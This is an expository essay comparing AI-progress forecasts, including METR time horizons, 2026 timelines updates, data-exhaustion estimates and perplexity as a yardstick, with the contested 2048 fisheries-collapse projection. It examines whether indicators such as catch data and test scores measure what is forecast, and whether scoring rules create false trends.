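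By August the group had become less happy with the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also said that people disagreed strongly about how far growth would be superexponential, which could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other indicators, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They preferred uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they subtracted 1 and extrapolated the growth of the remainder. A rise from 1.2 to 1.4 therefore counts as one doubling. The median dates became only slightly earlier.

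### The November 2026 revision

The group made a much larger change on 10 November, in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have found anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate surprising. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of so large a factor by November was less than 4%.

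The event changed again, this time to a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

They supported the new date with several calculations, most of which have the same parts as the 2048 projection.

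| What the forecasters extended | Resulting date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, on a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup that AI company staff report, on an exponential curve | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's published shares of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the research speedup that comes with each gain in a general capability score | July or December 2027 |
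| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The five dates are close together, but they are not fully independent. The second calculation and one version of the fourth rely on staff reports, and Lifland and colleagues themselves thought such reports might be too optimistic. When they also required the model to match a smaller speedup in May 2026, it gave a later date.

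The evidence for the 1.7 figure is also hard for outsiders to examine. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and METR said the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Froese and Branch could count the world's collapsed fisheries again because the UN's catch records were public, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can recheck the redacted evidence behind the 2027 date.

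Lifland and colleagues also used the date as a warning and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies did pause, the forecast's condition would no longer be met.

### When the text runs out

A forecast of depletion needs an estimate of the supply as well as a trend in use. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when AI developers would have used all the public text that people have written. Language models learn from this text, which researchers count in *tokens*, pieces of words that average about 0.8 of an English word. The first version of the paper, from November 2022, forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The 2024 version uses a revised method and gives a median of 2028 for public text as a whole, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

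The estimate of the supply of text multiplies the number of web pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. The median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After removing duplicates, developers can use only 10% to 40% of the text because the rest is of poor quality, which lowers the total. But they can train on the same text several times, which has the same effect as having three to five times as much of it. With both corrections, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens, growing by up to 10% a year.

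For demand they used the size of training sets, which had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2010. The largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Ignoring growth in the stock, the time until one training set is as large as the whole stock is

log(400 ÷ 10) ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years

which gives 2028, the same as the full model's median. The full model also allows for limits on computing power. The amount of text that a developer can use efficiently grows with the square root of the computation spent on training, and shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow that computation down. Villalobos and colleagues gave this constrained projection and the plain extension of the past trend equal weight. The two agree until around 2030, when the constrained one begins to flatten.

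Because demand grows so fast, even a large error in the estimated stock of text moves the date only modestly. The top of the interval for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, but at the historical rate demand grows 16-fold in a little over three years. Many developers train a model on more text than is efficient because the finished model then costs less to run, and the forecasters estimated that this could bring the date forward by about a year. Adding private messages and closed social media would delay it by about a year and a half, but they considered that unlikely because of privacy, legal and quality concerns.

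Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training set would be as large as the stock of public text written by people. They did not forecast that AI progress would stop then. They thought developers would probably get past the limit by using AI-generated text, other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from less data. Someone who remembers only the paper's title may think they made a stronger prediction, much as people took the 2048 date to mean that the sea would be empty.

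### Dates that rest on judgement

Judgement plays some part in all of these forecasts, but some rest on it almost entirely. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. She started from the doubling rate since 2019, which implied that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours to somewhat less than 20 by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and set her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

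Cotra fixed the date and forecast the indicator's value, the reverse of what Worm's group did. This is useful because the range shows in advance how surprising each result would be. Readers can see and dispute her adjustment from 20 to 24 hours, even though no formula produced it.

Panels of experts and practised forecasters reveal less of the reasoning behind their dates. The organisers define an event, each member gives a year or a probability, and the organisers publish the median. Two members can give the same year for opposite reasons, one expecting rapid technical progress and slow adoption and the other the reverse. The spread of answers shows how far the members disagree, but not how wrong they might be as a group. Panels can, however, consider things for which there is no historical data, such as a new law or a change in how AI companies work. A company leader who names a year in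 an interview may know things that outsiders don't, but has a commercial interest in what people believe about the company's progress. If the leader doesn't define the event, the forecast may be impossible to check even when the year arrives.

The table sets the forecasts that have identifiable parts beside the 2048 projection.

| Forecast | Indicator | Threshold | Curve | Condition | Date and stated uncertainty |
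|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm and co-authors, 2006 | Reported catches | Catch below 10% of its record, in every stock | Power curve | Trend in collapses continues | 2048; no interval |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 50% time horizon on software tasks | 167 hours | Exponential | Trend continues and carries over to real work | Mid-2029; 80% interval about two years wide, for measurement noise only |
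| AI 2027, benchmarks-and-gaps method, 2025 | RE-Bench score | Superhuman coder | Rise to the top score, then a judged time for each gap | Nothing outside the model intervenes | 2027 or 2028; 80% intervals from 2025 to 2044 or later |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Several measures of AI's effect on AI research | Superhuman AI researcher | Straight, exponential and simulated | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027; methods give February 2027 to mid-2028 |
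| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 revision | Size of training sets | Effective stock of public text | Exponential, mixed with a slower curve limited by computing power | Current development trends continue | 2028; range 2026 to 2032 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon on software tasks | None; she forecast the value | Exponential, adjusted by judgement | None stated | 24 hours by the end of 2026; 20th to 80th percentile 15 to 40 hours |

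## Checking whether the indicator measures what is forecast

Most of these forecasts use an indicator that is easier to measure than what people want to know. Port officials can weigh landed fish but not the fish still in the sea. A computer can score software in minutes, but finding out whether an engineer would use it takes an engineer's time. Using the indicator does little harm if the two quantities rise and fall together, which researchers can check wherever someone has measured both.

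### Haddock on Georges Bank

Murawski and colleagues based their objection to the 2048 date on one stock, Georges Bank haddock. It counted as collapsed in 2003, with landings at 8% of the 1965 record, yet the stock assessment put its spawning biomass, the weight of fish old enough to breed, at 91% of the 1965 level. They argued that landings also depend on fish prices and catch restrictions, and that a worldwide count built from landings has the same fault. They wrote that Worm's group should at least have calibrated catches against biomass for the many stocks with data on both.

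Worm's group replied that over the haddock stock's whole history, from 1963 to 2004, catch and biomass were correlated (r = 0.90) and their periods of collapse mostly coincided.

| Years | By catch | By biomass |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–1969 | Not collapsed | Not collapsed |
| 1970–1977 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 1978–1981 | Not collapsed | Not collapsed |
| 1982 | Not collapsed | Collapsed |
| 1983–1997 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
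| 1998–2003 | Collapsed | Not collapsed |
| 2004 | Not collapsed | Not collapsed |

The two measures agree in 35 of the 42 years. Six of the seven disagreements fall between 1998 and 2003, when the fish had recovered but the landings had not. In their reply to the letters, Worm's group attributed this to a delay of one to six years between a recovery under strict management and the rise in catches. Management here had included closing half the fishing grounds in 1994.

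A six-year delay barely affects a correlation over four decades, but it matters more for a projection, because a stock recovering under new catch limits still counts as collapsed in the last years of data, just before the extrapolation begins. Its status in 2003, for example, depends on its catch in 2003. The delay can also last much longer. Branch and colleagues reported in 2011 that haddock biomass had reached record highs while catches stayed low, because rules protecting other species in the same waters kept the fleet from catching all the haddock it was allowed.

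Haddock in 2003 was, however, a convenient example for the critics. Under US government rules, the stock was overfished every year from 1967 to 2002 and again in 2004. Murawski and colleagues described the only year in that 38-year period when it was not, although 2003 was also the last year in the 2006 paper's data.

### Hilborn's letter and the reply

Hilborn listed other reasons for catches to fall while fish remain plentiful. Managers may have cut the allowable catch, or buyers may have lost interest. Political changes can also reduce catches, as when coastal countries claimed the waters out to 200 miles and shut out foreign fleets. In his letter, Hilborn asked for evidence that the count of catch-based collapses followed the abundance of fish. He thought it clearly did not in the United States, where the share of overfished stocks was falling. His comparison was loose, because he gave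 no catch-based count for the same American stocks.

Worm's group defended its use of catch data by citing food supply and the scarcity of stock assessments, but neither point is relevant to whether catches follow the number of fish. To check this, the group compared its global curve with the FAO's assessments of fisheries, which began in 1974, and found changes of similar size.

The catch-based curve in that comparison counts only stocks whose catch is below a tenth of its record, whereas the FAO series counts every stock that the agency classed as overfished, depleted or recovering, a much broader group. Branch and colleagues later separated the FAO's categories. Depleted and recovering stocks, the closest match to collapsed ones, averaged 9% of the total between 1974 and 2008, stayed between 7% and 11%, and showed no trend. The catch-based method, applied to the FAO's catch records, put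 the collapsed share at 24% and showed it rising continuously. The FAO's overfished share did grow, so Worm's group had grounds for saying that the state of the world's fisheries had worsened, but not that the FAO's figures confirmed the rise in collapses.

### Measuring the same stocks both ways

In 2008 Kim de Mutsert and colleagues made the kind of comparison the letters had asked for, using fisheries in the Gulf of Mexico. They found that 80% of the stocks had collapsed at least once when judged by catch, compared with 21% when judged by biomass. Branch and colleagues, who cite these results, list the main sources of false collapses. Boats weren't targeting some species, so landings were sporadic, and some species lived mostly outside the Gulf. For others, reported commercial landings fell because anglers had taken over much of the catch. A count of stocks that have *ever* collapsed is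 especially vulnerable to such errors, since a stock with one misleading year stays in the count permanently.

Branch and colleagues then compared the two methods using assessed stocks from many parts of the world. They could classify 183 stocks by both methods for 2006. Of these, 22% had collapsed when judged by catch and 13% when judged by biomass. The gap was much wider for overfished stocks, which they call overexploited, at 46% by catch and 15% by biomass.

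| Status by biomass in 2006 | Share of all 183 stocks | Share of the stocks that had collapsed by catch |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 13% | 41% |
| Overexploited | 15% | 12% |
| Fully exploited | 49% | 34% |
| Developing (lightly fished) | 24% | 12% |

Catches give some information about whether a stock has collapsed. A stock that had collapsed by catch was three times as likely as the average stock to have collapsed by biomass, and the catch rule identified about 70% of the real collapses. But most of the stocks it marked as collapsed had not collapsed, and nearly half of all the stocks it marked were in good or fair condition.

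Catches did not overstate collapse by a constant proportion. If they had, multiplying the 2006 curve by 13/22 would correct the projection, moving the year in which it reaches 100% from 2048 to 2078. Measured by catch, the share of stocks either overexploited or collapsed kept rising until it reached 68% in 2006. Measured by biomass, it peaked at 31% in 1994 and then fell to 24% or 28% in 2006 (the paper gives both figures). There is no corrected date for these stocks, because a falling share never reaches 100%.

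Branch and colleagues checked individual cases on the US West Coast, starting with 70 stocks that had each yielded at least 10,000 tonnes in total since 1950. Based on catch, 34 of these counted as collapsed in 2008. The researchers asked local fisheries scientists about each of the 34. Three had definitely collapsed, and there was too little information to judge six more, so at most nine of the 34 (26%) were real collapses. These judgments rest partly on expert opinion, but most of the misclassifications have a documented cause.

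| Why the catch was low | Stocks |
|---|---|
| Officials split a group of species into separate entries in the records | 7 |
| Managers cut fishing to help other species recover | 7 |
| The market for the species shrank | 6 |
| Other reasons | 5 |

The first row weakens the defence of catches as a measure of food supply. When officials stop recording several species under one name and list them separately, landings under the old name fall to zero, but the same fish still reach the shops. Seven of these collapses therefore involved no loss of fish or food. The count also depended on which fisheries the researchers included. Lowering the minimum total landings from 10,000 tonnes to one raised the collapsed share on the West Coast from 49% to 66%, because the records contain many tiny fisheries whose landings come and go.

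### Fisheries that nobody has assessed

The main weakness in the case against catch data is that assessed stocks come mostly from industrial fisheries in rich countries. Governments most often limit catches in these countries, so a low catch there may well be due to regulation. Where there are no effective limits, boats usually keep fishing while there is something to catch, and a fall in landings is more likely to mean a fall in fish. The finding that 41% of catch-based collapses were real may therefore understate the share in the rest of the world.

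Branch and colleagues found that the catch-based method gave nearly the same results for the assessed stocks as for all the stocks in the FAO's records, which suggested to them that the two groups were in similar condition. But this inference relies on catches, which they had already shown to be a poor guide to a stock's condition. They also found that the method produces much the same pattern from randomly generated catches, so two groups in very different condition could produce the same results.

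The FAO's status reports, which cover about 445 stocks and 80% of the world's catch, provide better support. They too contained few collapses, and Branch and colleagues based their estimate that 7% to 13% of all stocks were collapsed on them. For some of those stocks, though, the FAO had little evidence except expert judgement and catch trends.

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist at the University of British Columbia, defended catch data against Hilborn and Branch in a pair of commentaries in *Nature* in February 2013. But in the extracts printed by Sackton (2013), a trade journalist who sided with Hilborn, Pauly called the 2048 date "weirdly precise" and wrote that nobody could predict the state of fisheries even ten years ahead. He was concerned that critics had moved from criticizing the date to dismissing the data behind it, which he thought would damage fisheries science far more than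 the 2006 paper had.

Researchers were using landings to judge a fishery's condition before the 2006 paper. Kleisner (2012) traces the practice to a 1984 FAO report, which said that fisheries usually go through growth, full exploitation, overexploitation and eventually collapse. In many places, landings are the only data available. *Interannual monsoon wind variability*, a study of East African fisheries, used official landings of herrings and anchovies because no other data on Tanzania's catch of these fish were openly available. It acknowledged that landings may not represent the stock, but cited research that had found the FAO's landing trends consistent with the biomass of fully assessed stocks.

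Pauly wanted better catch data. His project, the Sea Around Us, was checking the records of 180 countries and territories against figures such as fish consumption and trade. It found that catches were under-reported by 100% to 500% in many developing countries and by 30% to 50% in developed ones. Even errors this large need not affect the count of collapses if a country always reports the same share of its catch, because each year's figure is still the right fraction of the peak. But a change in that share can hide a collapse. Suppose a stock's real catch falls from a peak of 12,000 tonnes to 1,000, or 8% of the peak, while the share reported rises from a quarter to three-quarters. Reported landings then fall from 3,000 tonnes to 750, which is 25% of the reported peak, so the data no longer show a collapse. If the share reported fell instead, the data could show collapses that never happened.

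Hilborn and Branch agreed that assessing a fishery requires knowing its catch, but they objected to using catches alone. They found the 2048 projection hard to believe partly because they knew of large counterexamples, such as Alaska's salmon fisheries, which were in better condition than at any time since industrial fishing began. By 2013, neither side was defending 2048 as a date, but they still disagreed about what to do with fisheries for which a catch record is the only evidence.

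### Code that passes its tests

METR's time horizon and most other measures of AI's ability to do software work count an attempt as a success when an automatic scorer passes it. Readers of forecasts based on these measures usually want to know when AI will do useful work. Whether the measures are a good guide to that depends on how often the people who need the work would accept what the scorer has passed.

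The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users reported in open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code. One group of tests checks whether the change fixes the problem, and another checks whether everything else still works. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

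In March 2026 METR published a comparison of these tests with human judgement. It hired four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 changes covering 95 problems, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They decided whether they would merge each change into the project without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

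Maintainers do not always judge consistently, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this basis, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than with automatic scoring. Without this adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, nearly a third of it due to the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency.

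Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but did not meet the project's standards for readable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would have revised the code after the maintainer's comments. METR expected better instructions to remove many of the faults, and it did not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

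OpenAI warned that the automatic tests in such collections can also reject sound solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The tests erred mostly by passing bad work, much as catch data showed far more false collapses than it missed real ones.

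An earlier METR comparison, from 2025, used harder problems, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study. One model attempted 18 of these problems, and METR's own staff reviewed the results. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of its work was ready to merge without changes. The two studies suggest that the gap between passing tests and producing mergeable code may widen as tasks grow longer, which matters for a forecast about month-long tasks. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

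The forecast date depends more on whether the gap between test results and useful work is changing than on how large it is. Even a tenfold gap, if it stayed fixed, would delay the month-long horizon by only about a year at the recent pace. METR's evidence on whether the gap is changing is thin. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a widening, steady or narrowing gap. Both measures rose, whereas biomass and catches moved in opposite directions in the fisheries data.

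The maintainers in METR's sample came from only three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. To show that these projects were typical, METR noted that models' automatic scores on them were much the same as on the full set. But similar scores don't guarantee that maintainers of the other nine projects would accept the same share of the models' work. Branch and colleagues used the same reasoning about assessed fish stocks, and their argument has the same gap.

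### Developers with and without AI

A study can also measure whether AI helps people finish their work, instead of relying on scores. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

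The result surprised METR and many others because the best models could then solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. It fits the later finding on maintainers, since someone has to spend time rewriting code that passes its tests but isn't good enough to use as it is. The result is also a reason to doubt a popular substitute for measurement, asking people how much AI speeds them up, because the developers were wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work. Several of the November 2026 forecasts draw on such reports from staff at AI companies.

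METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR thought the results understated the benefit and changed the design of its experiment.

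The first trial tested models from early 2025, so its result can't be applied to those of late 2026. The sequence suggests that usefulness may follow test scores after a delay. Haddock landings, the indicator in the fishery case, rose years after the fish recovered, whereas AI test scores seem to have risen before usefulness did. If the delay were always a year, any date calculated from test scores would have to be moved a year later. Nobody has yet measured the delay well enough to say whether it is steady.

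### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an indicator that involves no tasks. He argued that AI developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is the loss with the logarithm undone. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

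Pachocki wanted the measure used to set shared safety limits. It would also appeal to forecasters, because it does not run out of hard questions and, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. OpenAI published the figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

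Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most relevant here is that loss does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability score combines results from many benchmarks.

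| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores lower than o1 or o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. Patel (2026) had written in June that loss can be extrapolated with remarkable accuracy but is only weakly related to the capabilities people care about.

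In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR's time horizons doubled repeatedly over the same period. A forecaster who extended the perplexity trend at the end of 2025 would have predicted near-stagnation and dated any given level of ability much too late. Summer flounder catches were misleading in the same way, because they stayed steady while the stock collapsed and recovered. A smooth series is easy to extrapolate, but its smoothness is no evidence that it measures what people want to forecast.

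Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't restrict. Or they could, as Lorica reports, spend the intervening time finding better ways to train models. Using the link between loss and capability to set limits would therefore weaken it. Comparing companies is also difficult in practice, because each measures loss on its own text and in its own units. OpenAI's test text, for example, came from its own code.

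Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method as placing models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The index is a broader indicator than loss, but it still consists of benchmark results. The comparison therefore shows that loss can miss large gains on tests, but not how much of those gains carries over to useful work. Two of the other measures Kaplan proposed go beyond general test scores: whether models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

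### What a calibration would require

Calibrating an indicator means measuring a sample of cases by both the indicator and the quantity it stands for, then using the comparison to correct the indicator elsewhere. In fisheries, the sample would have to include stocks from poor countries and places with weak management, where a low catch may mean something different. Researchers would classify each stock by catch and by biomass, count the false collapses and the missed ones, and repeat this for earlier years to see whether the proportions had changed. They would need these results before they could replace the catch-based share of collapsed stocks with a corrected share and an interval, and see whether it supported any projected date. Hilborn and Branch estimated in 2013 that collecting suitable data on six to eight fisheries in each of 40 countries would take ten years and cost $20 million.

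*Responses of fisheries ecosystems to marine heatwaves and other extreme events* made a more modest check. It used US landings in place of biomass but tested them against government trawl surveys, in which research vessels sample the fish directly. Such checks can also show that an indicator cannot be fixed. The Ocean Health Index, a scoring system published in *Nature* in 2012, used catch records to estimate that the world was getting 25% of the food it could sustainably take from the sea. *Ocean food provision index is seriously biased* (Branch, Hively and Hilborn, 2013) compared the index with the methods that managers use, found no correlation, and put the figure at 71% to 95%. The index's estimate of the maximum sustainable yield for Antarctic krill was 174 times too low, according to the extracts in Sackton.

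The equivalent for AI would be to give models a broad sample of real jobs, score the results automatically, and have the people who needed the work judge the same results without knowing who produced them. METR's maintainer study is a small version of this. A fuller study would go beyond open-source programming, let models revise their work after criticism, and record how long each job takes a person. It would also include human work throughout, since the maintainers rejected a third of the human work too. Researchers could then fit one time horizon to the automatic scores and another to the human verdicts, and compare their doubling times.

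Such a study would cost far less than assessing hundreds of fisheries, but its results would go out of date much sooner. Fish stocks change over years, whereas the newest model in METR's comparison was already about six months old when the results came out, and much stronger models have since replaced it. To learn whether the gap is growing, forecasters would need to repeat the calibration with each generation of models, using the same kinds of jobs and the same standard of acceptance.

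Fisheries scientists can also study stocks that have already collapsed, to see what catches look like when a stock has fallen below 10% of its unfished level. Nobody can yet do the same for the superhuman AI researcher in the November 2026 forecasts. Until one exists, researchers can calibrate their indicators only on less capable systems, and they have to extrapolate the relation between indicator and ability as well as the trend.

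## Checking whether the method would show a trend in random data

Even when an indicator measures the right thing, the rule for scoring it can create a trend that isn't in the data. Researchers check for this with a *null model*, a simulation in which nothing is changing. They run the simulated data through the same method and look for a trend in the output. Any trend they find comes from the method, which may also have produced some of the trend in the real results.

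### Five thousand fisheries with no decline

The fisheries scientists Wilberg and Miller (2007) ran this test on the 2048 projection in another technical comment in *Science*, which has the same title as the one by Hölker and colleagues. They generated 5,000 random series of yearly catches, each 34 to 54 years long. Every series varied around a constant average, so none of the simulated fisheries was in decline. Catches had an autocorrelation of 0.75 from one year to the next, so a good year was usually followed by another. They also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 80% of the average catch in one set of simulations and 110% in another.

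Wilberg and Miller then scored the series by the 2006 rule and calculated the share of fisheries in collapse each year. The share rose over time in both sets. Chance alone produced about half the level of collapse that Worm's group had reported when variation was 80%, and about the full level when it was 110%.

It is hard to say which setting is closer to the truth. Real catch records vary a lot partly because some fisheries did collapse, so a simulation that copies this variation includes the effects of some real collapses in data that is supposed to be random.

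### Ten years worked by hand

An invented fishery shows where the false trend comes from. Its catches vary by about 80% of their average, and those in years 6 to 10 almost exactly repeat those in years 1 to 5.

| Year | Catch (tonnes) | Record so far (tonnes) | Catch as share of ten-year record | Stage under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 40% | Developing |
| 2 | 90 | 400 | 9% | Undeveloped |
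| 3 | 700 | 700 | 70% | Fully exploited |
| 4 | 60 | 700 | 6% | Undeveloped |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | Fully exploited |
| 6 | 400 | 1,000 | 40% | Overfished |
| 7 | 90 | 1,000 | 9% | Collapsed |
| 8 | 700 | 1,000 | 70% | Fully exploited |
| 9 | 60 | 1,000 | 6% | Collapsed |
| 10 | 950 | 1,000 | 95% | Fully exploited |

Both collapses fall in the second half. The fishery landed 90 tonnes in year 2 and again in year 7, but only year 7 counts as a collapse, because a fishery can collapse only after its record year. The record, meaning the best catch so far, also grew from 400 tonnes in year 2 to 1,000 tonnes by year 7, so the same 90 tonnes went from 23% of the record to 9%. A record can never fall, and a longer series gives it more chances to rise, so an ordinary bad year looks worse by comparison as the series goes on.

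A new record of 1,100 tonnes in year 11 would turn both collapses into "undeveloped" years.

In a random series of T years, the record is equally likely to fall in any year, so the chance that it has come by year t is t/T. If a share q of catches is below a tenth of the record, the expected share of fisheries in collapse is roughly

q × t/T

Daan, Gislason and colleagues (2011), in *Apocalypse in world fisheries?*, used catches that were equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum, which makes q about 10%. Over 50 years, the collapsed share then rises in a straight line from almost nothing to 10%. Extending that line gives universal collapse in year 500. After another 50 years of random catches, the latest share would still be about 10%, so the new line would reach 100% in year 1,000. A forecast date that keeps moving later as years of data are added is a warning sign that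 the method is producing the trend.

### Year 50 seen from year 150

Branch and colleagues tested the effect of a longer series by simulating 20,000 trendless fisheries and scoring the first 50 years, the first 100 and the full 150. A fishery's status in year 50 shouldn't depend on what happens later, but with the longer series many fewer fisheries counted as overexploited or collapsed in that year, and many more as developing. This follows from the formula, because every fishery is at or past its record in year 50 of a 50-year series, but only half are in a 100-year series and a third in a 150-year series. The same thing happened to Pacific chub mackerel, which collapsed in the 1960s but counts as "developing" then because its record catches came in the 1980s.

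Branch and colleagues concluded that the catch-based picture of the world's stocks was almost identical to what random catches would produce. Random catches reproduce the direction of the trend better than its size. Branch and colleagues used random series with an autocorrelation of 0.5 and variation of 20% or 60%. With 20% variation, catches almost never fall to a tenth of their record high. With 60%, their formula implies that about 10% of the series are in collapse in the final year, compared with the 24% that the catch rule gave for the FAO's records. Random series reach 24% only when catches vary about as much as in Wilberg and Miller's higher setting.

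### The defence of the catch trend

In their 2007 technical reply, Worm and colleagues wrote that random processes could not explain the global decline in catch trends, and that the decline was consistent with falling abundance. Froese, Zeller and colleagues defended catch data more fully in *What catch data can tell us about the status of global fisheries* (2012). They changed the rule so that a fishery can count as collapsed at any time after its catch first passes half the record, even if it has not yet reached the record. Random series pass the halfway mark within a few years, after which the collapsed share stays flat at about 10%. The new rule made very little difference in the FAO's real records, where the collapsed share still rose, doubling between 1990 and 2008 to 24%.

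This is good evidence that the trend in catches was real. If the whole rise had come from the requirement that a collapse follow the record year, dropping the requirement would have flattened the real curve as well as the random one. Kleisner, Zeller and colleagues (2012), in *Using global catch data for inferences on the world's marine fisheries*, made a similar change and also got a flat line from 20,000 random series. They accepted that the original rule mechanically raises the collapsed share of random series over time, but objected that a simulation without growing fishing pressure doesn't resemble real fisheries, whose catches tend to have one distinct peak.

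Froese and colleagues also repeated the extension test on real catches. They classified 1,727 stocks using catch data up to 1999, then again using data up to 2009. In the added decade, 29% of the stocks set a new record catch, but the share of stocks classified as overexploited or collapsed in 1998 only moved from 50.6% to 50.5%. This result is less convincing than the flat line because they used the new rule, and random series would be about as stable under that rule.

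*A comment on "What catch data can tell us about the status of global fisheries"* (2013) rejected another of their claims, that a stock's record catch predicts its maximum sustainable yield. The flat line doesn't depend on that claim, but it shows only that catches, not necessarily fish populations, fell in a growing share of fisheries.

The critics were still right that the original rule exaggerated the problem. In *Assessing global marine fishery status with a revised dynamic catch-based method*, Anderson, Branch and colleagues (2012) revised the rule to remove this bias. Their team included H. K. Lotze, who had signed Worm's 2007 reply. They smoothed the catch data, counted fisheries within three years of their peak as developing, and matched the thresholds to stock assessments. They classed 16% of the world's fisheries as collapsed or closed in 2006, compared with 24% under the old rule.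 The curve behind the 2048 date was fitted to uncorrected shares, so the bias probably caused part of its steepness.

### A line through record-holders

METR's main trend line for AI time horizons also runs through record-holders, the models that were the best available when they came out, so it can hardly fall. Even if AI had not improved since 2019 and models had differed only by luck, the best result so far would have risen now and then.

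Records set by chance are rare, though. If n models come out in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of record-setters is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The size of the rise depends on how noisy the measurements are. METR (2026) wrote in a January note on the limits of its method that errors had usually been about a factor of two in each direction. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. The table shows what to expect with no progress.

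| Models tested | Expected record-setters | Expected best result, in doublings above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 33 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

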